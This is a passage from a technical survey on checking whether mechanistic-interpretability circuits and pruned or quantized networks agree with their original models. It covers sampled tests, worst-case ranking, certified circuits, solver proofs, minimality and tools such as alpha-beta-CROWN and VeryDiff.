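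Under this rule, every attempt uses up another set of prompts, and the results can't be pooled. The quote task twice produced perfect scores on 256 fresh prompts, but each protocol selected its circuit anew, so those scores apply to the circuits selected earlier and are not evidence about the 17-connection circuit that failed once in protocol C.

If we treat the fresh prompts as random draws, the final bracket circuit's failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, and the final quote circuit's is below about 0.9%. These bounds are only a rough guide because Somani's prompt generators are deterministic. Somani describes all these scores as measurements, not proofs.

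After protocol C, Somani stopped searching for circuits of this kind. Somani later constructed the three-connection quotation circuit and then checked it exhaustively. This circuit covers all 1,280 prompts from protocol C, but the 0.23% limit for 1,280 draws doesn't apply to it because Somani used all of those prompts to build it.

Both tasks require finding the opening mark and copying its type. Somani therefore argues that the circuits differ in size because of how this particular model spreads the two behaviours over its parts, not because of how hard the tasks are. A researcher can't assume that a simple task has a small exact circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off as a general tendency for smaller circuits to be less faithful.

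### Ranking inputs by disagreement

Averaging over a sample discards information about individual inputs that researchers have already collected. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead ranked inputs by the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, then examined those with the highest divergence.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran each circuit by replacing the contributions from outside it with those from a second prompt. The original datasets restrict which prompts can be paired. In IOI, for example, both prompts mention the same place and object. The researchers also tried dropping these restrictions, pairing each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts to get a million pairs per task. This is a sampled version of the combined condition in which the input and the outside activations vary independently.

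| Circuit | Pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | restricted | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Greater-than | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI | restricted | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| IOI | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | restricted | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Docstring | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

With restricted pairs, the largest divergence for IOI was about 15 times the mean. The prompts behind such failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob had fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model predicted "Stephen", while the circuit confidently predicted "Jacob". With unrestricted pairs, the worst IOI prompt had Sean giving a basketball to Tiffany. The model's top choice was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". When the original model gives a token a probability near 1, a divergence of 14 means the circuit gives that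 token a probability of about one in a million.

The IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts about a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts, but they had not found such a mechanism, and several of the worst prompts were about a basketball. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst unrestricted pairs, its top choice matched the model's.

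One can object that unrestricted pairs are unfair to circuits that were found and tested with restricted ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the proposed explanation of IOI involves only the names, so changing the place or object outside the circuit should not matter. In the table, the mean for IOI rises almost ninefold without the restrictions, which partly supports the objection. But the restricted results also contain clear failures, which count whether or not the reply is right.

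The largest divergence in a sample may be smaller than the largest in the domain. The million pairs reuse the same 1,000 prompts on each side, so they are not independent draws, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest counting them as 1,000 when calculating confidence. The ranking is better for finding disagreements than for ruling them out, and anyone can rerun the counterexamples it finds.

They hoped to build their worst-case measures into the search for circuits. Somani's margin-first rule in protocol C does something similar, but it ranks by how far the right answer leads rather than by divergence from the model.

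*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into subcomponents and searches adversarially for damaging ways to ablate those that should not matter for a given input. The paper argues that choosing the worst possible ablation separately for each input would be too strict. Suppose that 100 inactive mechanisms each add a little noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that the noise cancels out. An adversary who removes only the negative half shifts the output by 0.5, even though none of the mechanisms matters for that input. The paper instead favours looking for a single set of ablations that does damage across many inputs, which is more likely to reveal a systematic mistake in the decomposition.

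### Certifying the choice of components

A different weakness of sampled evidence is that another sample might have produced another circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, offer a guarantee against this. Their method works with any algorithm that turns a set of examples into a circuit:

1. Delete each example at random with a fixed probability, and run the algorithm on what remains.
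2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the algorithm includes each component.
3. Keep a component if the data show, at an overall confidence of 99.9%, that its inclusion rate exceeds a threshold τ. Exclude it if its exclusion rate does, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers a number of edits r to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. If q is the deletion probability, a random subsample contains none of the r edited examples with probability q^r. In those cases the edits change nothing. In the worst case they reverse the result in all the others, so an inclusion rate above τ stays above τ − (1 − q^r). The majority survives as long as this is at least one half, which gives

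r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln q⌋

For their image classifiers, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and q = 0.6, so r = 1 and the certificate covers one edit to a set of 50 images. On language tasks, they certified up to 59 edits by deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. The dataset has 100 prompts, so each run keeps one on average.

Their theorem is slightly stronger than their proof supports. It states that the decision to keep or exclude a component stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. For example, an algorithm might drop a component whenever one particular image is present. Without that image in the dataset, the inclusion rate is 100%. Adding it lowers the rate to 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the method would abstain and the circuit would change.

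*Certified Circuits* reports up to 56% higher accuracy and up to 80% fewer components for certified circuits than for circuits found by the same algorithms without certification. The accuracy figure comes from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. On these photographs, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy and the uncertified ones 60%, while the full model, ResNet-101, scored 7%.

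In these results, circuits that are selected stably can still disagree with the model on most images. If the circuits are right on 94% of the images and the model is right on 7%, they must disagree on at least 87%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the circuits are right on 95% and the model on 78%, so they disagree on at least 17%. Each image on which they disagree is a counterexample when the original model is the specification.

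Higher accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean that the circuits recognize objects better. Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a network that labeled every picture "African crocodile" would get a perfect score on crocodiles. For ordinary ImageNet, they also measured accuracy on the same images they had used to extract the circuits, but their language tests used held-out prompts.

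A stable circuit may also depend on the algorithm that found it. Li and Subramani ran two discovery methods on the same tasks, and the resulting sets of heads and MLP blocks shared on average only 23% of their combined members. The circuits that one method found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%. Certification could make each method's circuits stable without making the two methods agree more.

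Conversely, circuits can agree well with the model even when the choice of components is unstable. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one group of words also worked on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

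## Solver proofs for circuits over continuous input regions

A verifier can cover a whole input domain, but a standard verifier takes only one network, and checking that a circuit agrees with the original model involves two. In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Hadad and colleagues therefore join the circuit and the model into a single network. They then use the verifier to check, one component at a time, what the circuit can leave out.

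### Joining the circuit to the original

For input robustness, where the outside activations stay constant and the input varies, Hadad and colleagues build a *paired encoding* (they call it a siamese encoding):

1. Copy the network and connect the copy to the same input as the original, so that both always receive the same image.
2. In the copy, fix every activation outside the circuit to its patching value, so that the copy computes the circuit's output.
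3. Put the two lists of logits side by side as the output of the joint network. A classifier with 10 classes gives 20 outputs.
4. Give the verifier the region of inputs and the condition to prove. For the correct class k, this is |fₖ(x) − cₖ(x)| ≤ δ.

The result is an ordinary query about one network. The condition |fₖ − cₖ| ≤ δ is equivalent to two linear ones, fₖ − cₖ ≤ δ and cₖ − fₖ ≤ δ, so the absolute value causes no difficulty.

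Verifying patching robustness requires different wiring because the circuit's input stays constant while the activations outside it vary. The joint network takes two inputs, running the full network on any image z in the region and the circuit on the reference image x. Connections copy the outside activations that feed into the circuit from the full network's run on z, so they all come from the same image, as the definition requires. The verifier compares the circuit's logit with fₖ(x), a constant that Hadad and colleagues compute beforehand.

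The combined condition, in which the input and the outside activations vary independently, needs three branches. One full network supplies the outside activations, a second supplies the logits the circuit must match, and the circuit runs on the same image as the second.

### How the verifier bounds the difference

Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, whose team develops the tool, report in *Clip-and-Verify* that it won every edition of the annual competition for neural network verification tools from 2021 to 2025. The organizers run every tool on standard hardware, with settings chosen by the tool's developers, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

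The tool combines bound propagation with branch and bound. In bound propagation, it first finds a range, from l to u, for the weighted sum z that enters each ReLU unit. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit stays in one phase throughout the region. Otherwise the unit is *unstable*, and the tool encloses its output between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Starting from the output, the tool replaces each ReLU with whichever line gives a valid bound, layer by layer, until it has a linear expression w·x + b in the input. If each pixel can move by up to ε from its value in the image x₀, the expression is at most

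w·x₀ + b + ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights w. This one calculation covers every image in the region.

In the running example, the circuit leaves out the term 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), and the domain is 0 to 0.94. Bounding f and c separately allowed a difference of up to 1.14. In the joint network, ReLU(x) is active over the whole domain in both copies, so both equal x and cancel. For the missing unit, z = x − 0.9 ranges from −0.9 to 0.04, and the upper line simplifies to 0.04x/0.94. This is at most 0.04, so the missing term is at most 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. The lower line with α = 0 shows that the difference is never negative. These bounds prove that f and c agree at a tolerance of 0.2.

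The cancellation works less well when the shared unit is unstable. Suppose that x runs from −1 to 1 and that both networks consist only of ReLU(x), so the true difference is zero. The tool bounds the two copies separately. It uses the upper line (x + 1)/2 for one and the lower line αx for the other, which gives

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side reaches 1. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5 everywhere, and no slope gives a smaller maximum. Because 0.5 exceeds a tolerance of 0.2, bound propagation alone can't prove that the network matches itself to within that tolerance.

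Choosing α well still halved the bound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) introduced tuning these slopes with gradient steps within branch and bound.

Branch and bound then handles the remaining gap by splitting an unstable unit into its two phases. In the example, when x is at least 0, the first copy outputs x and the second copy's lower line with α = 1 is also x, so the bound on the difference is 0. When x is negative, the first copy outputs 0 and the lower line with α = 0 is also 0, which gives the same bound. If a case remains undecided, the tool splits another unit within it. The method is complete because no approximation remains once the tool has split every unstable unit.

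The tool also has to use the information that each split provides. Suppose that in the case x ≥ 0 the expression left to bound is −x. Its maximum over the original region is 1, at x = −1, even though this point does not belong to the case. Older tools handled such constraints with linear programming, which is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, instead add a multiple of the constraint to the expression:

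−x ≤ −x + βx whenever x ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0

With β = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so the bound falls from 1 to 0. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for a good β by gradient steps and stop at any point and still have a sound bound. The calculation runs on graphics processors, and Wang and colleagues report that it is up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming.

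### Circuits found by sampling and by proof

Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on four small vision models. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and the fourth is the TaxiNet network for taxiing aircraft. In the digit classifier, each component is a neuron. They mostly give its size as 31 neurons, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34, a figure they use elsewhere. The other models each have between 8 and 72 components, all of them convolutional filters. The fully connected layers after the filters were not treated as components.

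Each search started from the full network and went through the components from the last layer to the first, removing a component if the remaining circuit still passed a check. In the sampled version, the circuit passed if its logit for the correct class was within δ of the original's on three images. In the proved version, the verifier had to prove this for every image in small regions around the same three. A component has to stay if the verifier reaches its limit of 45 seconds of branch and bound without deciding.

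The three images came from one class, and the original model classified all of them correctly. For TaxiNet, which has no classes, Hadad and colleagues chose images with small prediction errors. They repeated the search on 129 batches of traffic signs and 100 batches for each of the other models. They then used the verifier to check the sampled circuits over the same regions, with zero patching throughout.

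| Model | Components | Pixel change allowed | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuit: robust | Proved circuit: size | Proved circuit: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 or 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

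The proved circuits were all robust by design, because the search only makes removals that the verifier has approved. The more interesting results are that most of the sampled circuits failed and that the proved ones were only 2% to 26% larger on average. The proved searches took longer, while the sampled searches averaged less than a second in every case.

The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage. A search that checks only three images keeps removing components until the circuit's difference from the model on at least one of them is close to the tolerance. A small change to that image can then push the difference over the limit. A more careful search without a verifier could sample hundreds of altered images in each region, or use a tolerance of 1 and claim agreement only within 2. Hadad and colleagues tried several tolerances, but judged each circuit at the tolerance used to find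 it. The experiment therefore shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement in the regions around them, but it does not test how well a more careful sampled search would do.

Hadad and colleagues also write that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits, which overstates their results. These networks are continuous functions, so if the difference is strictly below the tolerance at an image, it stays below the tolerance throughout some small region around that image. Consistent with this, halving the permitted pixel change on digits to 0.005 raised the share of sampled circuits that were robust from 19.2% to 46%. On TaxiNet, reducing it from 0.005 to 0.001 raised the share from 9.5% to 62.2%.

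The regions are small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, ordinary image files store values in steps of about 0.004. A region that allows a change of 0.001 therefore contains no other image that such a file could store, so the failures on traffic signs occur at brightness values between the ones in the files. Each circuit also covers the surroundings of only three images, so the 129 traffic-sign proofs concern 129 separate searches. None of them shows that one circuit accounts for how the model recognizes a particular type of sign, such as a roundabout sign.

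Small robust circuits are much harder to find over larger regions. When Hadad and colleagues allowed each pixel of a digit to change by 0.05, no sampled circuit was robust. The proved circuits kept 28.75 neurons on average, which is 85% or 93% of the network, depending on which count of its neurons is right. On TaxiNet, with a change of 0.01, the proved circuits kept 7.9 of the 8 filters. Because these circuits contain almost the whole network, they explain very little about how it works.

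But the digit classifier probably doesn't need all those neurons. The comparison uses only the correct class's logit, so the nine output neurons for the other classes can't affect it. That leaves at most 25 of the 34 neurons that could matter, fewer than the average proved circuit contained. Most likely, the verifier failed to prove in time that some removals were harmless. The search starts with the output neurons, when the circuit is still almost identical to the original, which is when bounding the two copies separately loses the most precision. Some of the growth in circuit size with larger regions may therefore come from the verifier's limits rather than the model.

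The size of the circuits also depends on the output comparison. When Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, the sampled digit circuits averaged only 5.2 neurons, and 73% of them were robust. The proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons. The finding that proofs add little to circuit size therefore holds for the logit difference but not for this comparison.

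On digits, raising the tolerance from 0.5 to 3 increased the robust share of sampled circuits from 15.6% to 34%, but on TaxiNet, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 reduced the share from 32.1% to 6.1%. A looser tolerance is easier to satisfy, but it also lets the search remove more components.

Hadad and colleagues excluded batches where the verifier timed out while checking the sampled circuit. These made up 5% of batches on TaxiNet and less than 2% on the other models, too few to change the conclusion. Even if every excluded TaxiNet circuit were robust, the share of robust circuits would rise only from 9.5% to about 14%.

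The two kinds of circuit share most of their components. On digits with a pixel change of 0.01, proved circuits had an average of 4.1 neurons that their sampled counterparts lacked, while the sampled circuits had an average of 0.8 that the proved ones lacked. It might therefore take less computation to start from a sampled circuit and add components until the verifier finds a proof than to run a query for every component in the network.

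In one image of a bird, Hadad and colleagues found that the proved circuit kept an extra first-layer filter, which responded strongly where a damaging perturbation was concentrated. The three filters common to both circuits responded weakly or negatively there. The researchers suggest that the extra filter may stabilize the circuit, but only as an informal observation about this one image.

### Varying the activations outside the circuit

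In a second set of experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits that are robust to patching. They compared these with circuits from two sampled searches, one that set activations outside the circuit to zero and one that set them to their averages. The verifier then checked every circuit using outside activations from the original model's runs on slightly altered versions of the same image.

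| Model | Pixel change allowed | Tolerance | Zero patching: size, robust | Average patching: size, robust | Proved circuit: size | Proved circuit: search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

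Timeouts matter more on CIFAR-10, where they led Hadad and colleagues to exclude 31% of the batches, even though the final checks had a longer limit of 120 seconds. The share of robust circuits among all 100 batches could therefore be from 32% to 63% for zero patching and from 23% to 54% for average patching. Many sampled circuits fail even at the upper ends of these ranges, but the table's percentages are less precise than they look. The CIFAR-10 circuits also keep about 90% of the filters whichever method found them, so none of them narrows the model down much.

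The verifier also tested the sampled circuits with different values for the activations outside the circuit than the search had used. The search set these activations to zero, so it found circuits that work with zeros. Failing the verifier's test shows only that the original claim about zero patching depends on the choice of zeros, not that the claim is false.

The proved digit circuits are smaller than the sampled ones, despite meeting a condition that the sampled ones often fail, because the outside activations come from an image almost identical to the one the circuit is processing. If the permitted pixel change were zero, every outside activation would keep its original value, and the empty circuit would match the model perfectly. The proved digit circuits averaged 11.3 neurons with a permitted change of 0.005 and 23.2 with a change of 0.05. A small circuit may therefore pass this test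 because the rest of the network has already processed nearly the same image.

### Four grades of minimality

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that agrees with the model, since it should be the easiest to understand. The searches above don't promise to find it. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality:

- A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks agreement.
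- It is *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks agreement.
- It is *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components breaks agreement.
- It is *cardinally minimal* if no agreeing circuit has fewer components.

They illustrate these with a toy network of six components that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines its components by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The components are

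v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0

Equal components cancel, so the whole network outputs x₂. Agreement here means the same output on all four possible inputs.

The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal, since it outputs x₂ on its own. The circuit {v₂, v₄} also outputs x₂ and is subset-minimal, because neither component is enough alone, but it is not cardinally minimal, because {v₁} is half its size. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal, because removing any one component breaks it but v₂ and v₃ can be removed together.

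Hadad and colleagues give {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of these five changes the output for some input, so the circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a better example, because removing v₆ has no effect on its output, while removing v₁ does.

Stronger grades of minimality generally take more queries to the verifier. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by putting the components in a fixed order and testing whether the circuit still agrees with the model after the first half is removed. If it does, the search tries removing more components, and otherwise fewer, until it finds a point where removing one more breaks agreement. For the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 model, this takes at most 7 queries.

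The search in the main experiments tests each of the 72 components once. A component that was necessary when the search tested it may become removable after the search removes others. To guarantee local minimality, the search must repeat passes until one removes nothing, which can take up to 72 + 71 + … + 1 = 2,628 checks. The single pass on this model took about 41 seconds per filter, and at that rate the worst case would take about 30 hours.

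Even repeated passes can end with a circuit far larger than necessary. In the XOR network, a search that starts with all six components can remove v₆ and then nothing else, so it returns five components when one is enough. In the three-unit network g, whose first two units cancel, the search keeps all three units because removing any one of them changes the output.

### When adding components never breaks agreement

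Both failures occur because a circuit that agrees can stop agreeing when it gains a component. For example, {v₁} agrees with the XOR network, but {v₁, v₂} does not. A condition is *monotonic* if every circuit that contains an agreeing circuit also agrees.

If the condition is monotonic, a single pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search returns a circuit C, but a smaller circuit S inside C also agrees with the model. Take any component in C but not in S. When the search tested removing that component, the remaining circuit still contained all of S, so by monotonicity it agreed with the model, and the search would have removed the component. But the component is in C, so no such S exists.

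The combined condition is monotonic if the patching region D′ contains the input region D and, for any mixture of activations from different inputs in D′, a single input in D′ produces that mixture.

Choosing a larger D′ easily satisfies the first assumption, but the second is almost never true of a network with several layers. It would require a single input that produces both the first-layer activations of an input z and the second-layer activations of another input z′. The first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so the second layer would have to respond identically to z and z′. Since this applies to every pair of inputs in D′, the second layer and everything after it, including the output, would have to be constant over the region, and every circuit, even the empty one, would then pass the combined condition.

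The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee subset-minimality for the digit classifier, which has two hidden layers, in any region where its output varies. The combined condition might still be monotonic there, but Hadad and colleagues don't establish this. The argument for subset-minimality also holds only if every check returns the true answer. If the search keeps a component because the verifier timed out, that component may have been removable.

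### A lower bound on circuit size

If the condition is monotonic, failed removals also show how small an agreeing circuit could be. If removing a set of components B from the full network breaks agreement, every agreeing circuit must contain at least one member of B. Otherwise, the network without B would contain an agreeing circuit and, by monotonicity, would also agree. Hadad and colleagues call B a *blocking set*.

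For example, suppose that {a, b}, {b, c} and {d} are blocking sets. Any agreeing circuit needs d, and it also needs either b or both a and c. The smallest set that contains a member of each blocking set, called a *minimum hitting set*, is {b, d}, so no agreeing circuit has fewer than two components. This size is still a lower bound if other blocking sets are unknown, because finding more cannot reduce it. If the minimum hitting set agrees with the model, it is a smallest agreeing circuit.

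The algorithm removes each component from the full network, then each pair, then each group of three, skipping any group that contains a blocking set already found. After each stage, a separate solver computes the minimum hitting set, and the verifier checks whether that set agrees with the model. Thirty-four neurons form 561 pairs and 5,984 groups of three, so one run can require thousands of queries. The queries are independent, and Hadad and colleagues ran them on 14 parallel workers.

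Without monotonicity, the bound can be wrong. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks agreement, so the algorithm would treat each of them as a blocking set and conclude that every agreeing circuit has at least five components, even though {v₁} is an agreeing circuit with only one. Timeouts can also make the lower bound too high. A set of components is a blocking set only if removing it breaks agreement, but the algorithm may count a set as blocking when the verifier has only failed to prove agreement.

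Hadad and colleagues tested the method on the digit classifier, using the combined condition on 50 regions, each around a single image. They allowed pixel changes of 0.01 in the circuit's input and 0.012 in the image supplying the outside activations. They set the tolerance to 2 and limited each query to 30 seconds. The binary search was fastest but returned the largest circuits. The single pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was slowest.

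In some runs, the circuit from the single pass was the same size as the lower bound, and in some the hitting set passed the verifier's check. If the condition is monotonic on this network, those circuits are the smallest possible. A circuit smaller than its bound would have disproved monotonicity. None of the 50 runs produced one, but that doesn't prove the condition is monotonic.

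## Solver comparisons of compressed networks with their originals

Most research on proving that two networks agree has come from work on compression, not interpretability. Engineers who prune a network, or *quantize* it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, usually compare its accuracy before and after. But two networks with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different inputs. A solver can instead check the compressed copy against the original over a whole region of inputs. The claim has the same form as for a circuit, except that the compressed copy is a complete network, so there are no outside activations to patch.

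### From Boolean formulas to path enumeration

In 2018, Narodytska and colleagues translated binarized networks into Boolean formulas. The weights and activations in these networks are all +1 or −1, so each unit only checks whether enough of its inputs match the signs of its weights. A Boolean solver can then search for an input on which two such networks differ. The translation is exact, but it doesn't cover networks with ordinary real-valued weights.

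Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz compared ReLU networks in 2020 with *mixed-integer programming*, which optimizes a quantity under linear constraints while restricting some variables to whole numbers. Suppose a unit's weighted sum z can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The encoding gives the unit an output y and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

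If a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and if a = 0, they force y = 0. The solver looks for the input with the largest difference between the two networks, which can have completely different structures. However, every unstable unit adds another choice between 0 and 1. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) report in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that the method worked on small examples, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 84 ReLU units in total. In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues applied SMT solvers, general tools for logical combinations of arithmetic conditions, to the problem.

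The 2021 paper introduced a tool called NNEquiv, which enumerates the paths that inputs can take through the two networks:

1. Start with the whole input region and push it through the original model. At each unstable unit, split the region into a part where the unit is active and a part where it is inactive.
2. Push each resulting piece through the compressed copy, splitting it further where necessary.
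3. Both networks are now linear on every piece, so a linear program can find their largest difference there.

NNEquiv outperformed the mixed-integer program on four of five benchmarks for numerical agreement. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially, and a compressed copy that closely resembles the original also produces very thin pieces. For example, if a unit switches on at x = 0.5 in the original and at x = 0.501 in the copy, the second split produces a piece only 0.001 wide. Linear-programming software is unreliable on such thin pieces, so NNEquiv uses exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.

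### Tracking the difference layer by layer

*Differential verification* uses the similarity between a compressed network and its original. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with two tools, ReluDiff and NeuroDiff, which bound the difference between the two networks at every layer instead of comparing only their outputs.

In the running example, the original is f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and the circuit is c(x) = ReLU(x). On the domain from 0 to 0.9, both outputs range from 0 to 0.9, so bounding each one separately allows a difference of up to 0.9. A differential analysis uses the fact that both networks receive the same x. The first unit has the same weights in both networks, so its outputs differ by 0. The second unit is missing from the circuit, so the difference is that unit's output in the original, which is 0 because x − 0.9 is never positive. The networks' outputs therefore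 differ by 0 + 5·0 = 0.

The general rule for a layer's weighted sums is simple. Let x and y be the activations that enter the layer in the original and in the copy, with weights W₁ and W₂ and constants b₁ and b₂. Then

(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the changes compression made in this layer. If compression changed little, all three terms can be small even when x and y vary widely. The ReLU that follows cannot enlarge the difference or reverse its sign, so ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) always lies between 0 and x − y.

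ReluDiff and NeuroDiff worked well when the copy's weights were the original's cut to fewer bits, for example from 32 to 16. They require both networks to have the same structure, and they become less effective the more the weights differ.

### How VeryDiff uses zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the verification conference TACAS in 2025, represents sets of activations as *zonotopes*. A zonotope describes each value by a centre plus multiples of shared error terms:

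c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ, where each e can be any number from −1 to 1

Two values that depend on the same input share its error term, so the analysis tracks how they vary together. It computes weighted sums of zonotopes exactly. An unstable ReLU is not linear, so the tool approximates it and adds a new error term for the approximation error.

Suppose that the original is ReLU(x), that compression has rounded its weight from 1 to 0.9, and that x runs from −1 to 1. Then x = e₁. Over this range, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and the copy's output has similar limits:

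original: 0.25 + 0.5e₁ + 0.25e₂

copy: 0.225 + 0.45e₁ + 0.225e₃

Subtracting one from the other gives 0.025 + 0.05e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.225e₃, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.55. The true difference is never more than 0.1. The bound is loose because the subtraction treats e₂ and e₃ as unrelated, although they come from nearly identical approximations.

VeryDiff therefore propagates a third zonotope for the difference. Before the ReLU, the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1e₁. After the ReLU, it lies between 0 and 0.1e₁. VeryDiff encloses it in 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so the tool can prove agreement at a tolerance of 0.2 without splitting anything.

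When two networks are identical, a differential zonotope bounds their difference at exactly 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two copies of a network with two hidden units. In the paper's example, separate zonotopes allow a difference from −1 to 1. The standard approximation of the unstable unit is half as wide as the one used there and would give −0.5 to 0.5, but neither version proves that the copies are identical.

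Each of two corresponding units may be active, inactive or unstable, which gives nine combinations. VeryDiff needs a new approximation of the difference in only three of them, when both units are unstable or when either one is active and the other is unstable. If the final bound is too loose, the tool halves the input region along the dimension it estimates to matter most and tries again on each half. It never splits individual units into phases, so unlike α,β-CROWN, it doesn't guarantee an answer given unlimited time.

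### Results on pruned networks

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with other tools on several sets of networks. The table shows three of their comparisons with α,β-CROWN.

| Original networks | Compressed copies | Claim checked | Queries | VeryDiff proofs | α,β-CROWN proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft controllers, 300 units | 5–30% of units pruned | outputs within 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 121 |
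| Digit classifier, 200 units | 5% of units pruned | outputs within 1 | 701 | 352 | 175 |
| Particle-jet classifiers, 40–160 units | 10–50% of units pruned, then retrained | same class where the original is confident | 1,600 | 77 | 18 |

On the aircraft controllers, VeryDiff also found 153 counterexamples, which left only three queries undecided. NNEquiv proved 37 of these claims and the mixed-integer program proved 16. On the digit classifier, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples to VeryDiff's 62, probably because α,β-CROWN runs dedicated attacks before it attempts a proof.

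Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with NeuroDiff, whose implementation bounds only one output. The comparison used 1,089 queries on networks of three sizes, including the largest in the evaluation, which were digit classifiers with 3,072 units. VeryDiff proved 457 single-output claims, and NeuroDiff proved 410.

For the particle-jet classifiers, the paper reports a median speed-up of 324.5 times over α,β-CROWN. That median covers only the queries that both tools proved, which is at most 18 of the 1,600. The number of proofs, 77 against 18 for α,β-CROWN, is therefore better evidence than the speed-up. For both results, Teuber and colleagues ran the tools on a single processor thread with a limit of ten minutes per query, although α,β-CROWN is designed to run on graphics processors.

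Differential reasoning explains little of that gap. With it switched off, VeryDiff still proved 73 claims, four times as many as α,β-CROWN. It had proved 70 of these with differential reasoning on, when it proved 77 in total, and the other 3 were new. Much of the advantage must come from other parts of the tool, perhaps how it splits the input region, which suits networks with only 16 inputs. Differential reasoning did make some proofs much faster. For one copy with 10% of its units pruned, VeryDiff used it to prove agreement at a confidence threshold of 0.9 in 300 seconds. Without it, VeryDiff had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes, despite making four times as many splits.

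Differential reasoning makes a much clearer difference on images. VeryDiff proved 352 claims about the digit classifier in the table with differential reasoning and only 23 without it. On digit classifiers retrained after losing 21% or 51% of their weights, it proved 484 claims with differential reasoning and 106 without. On the aircraft controllers, which have only five inputs, it proved 150 with and 149 without.

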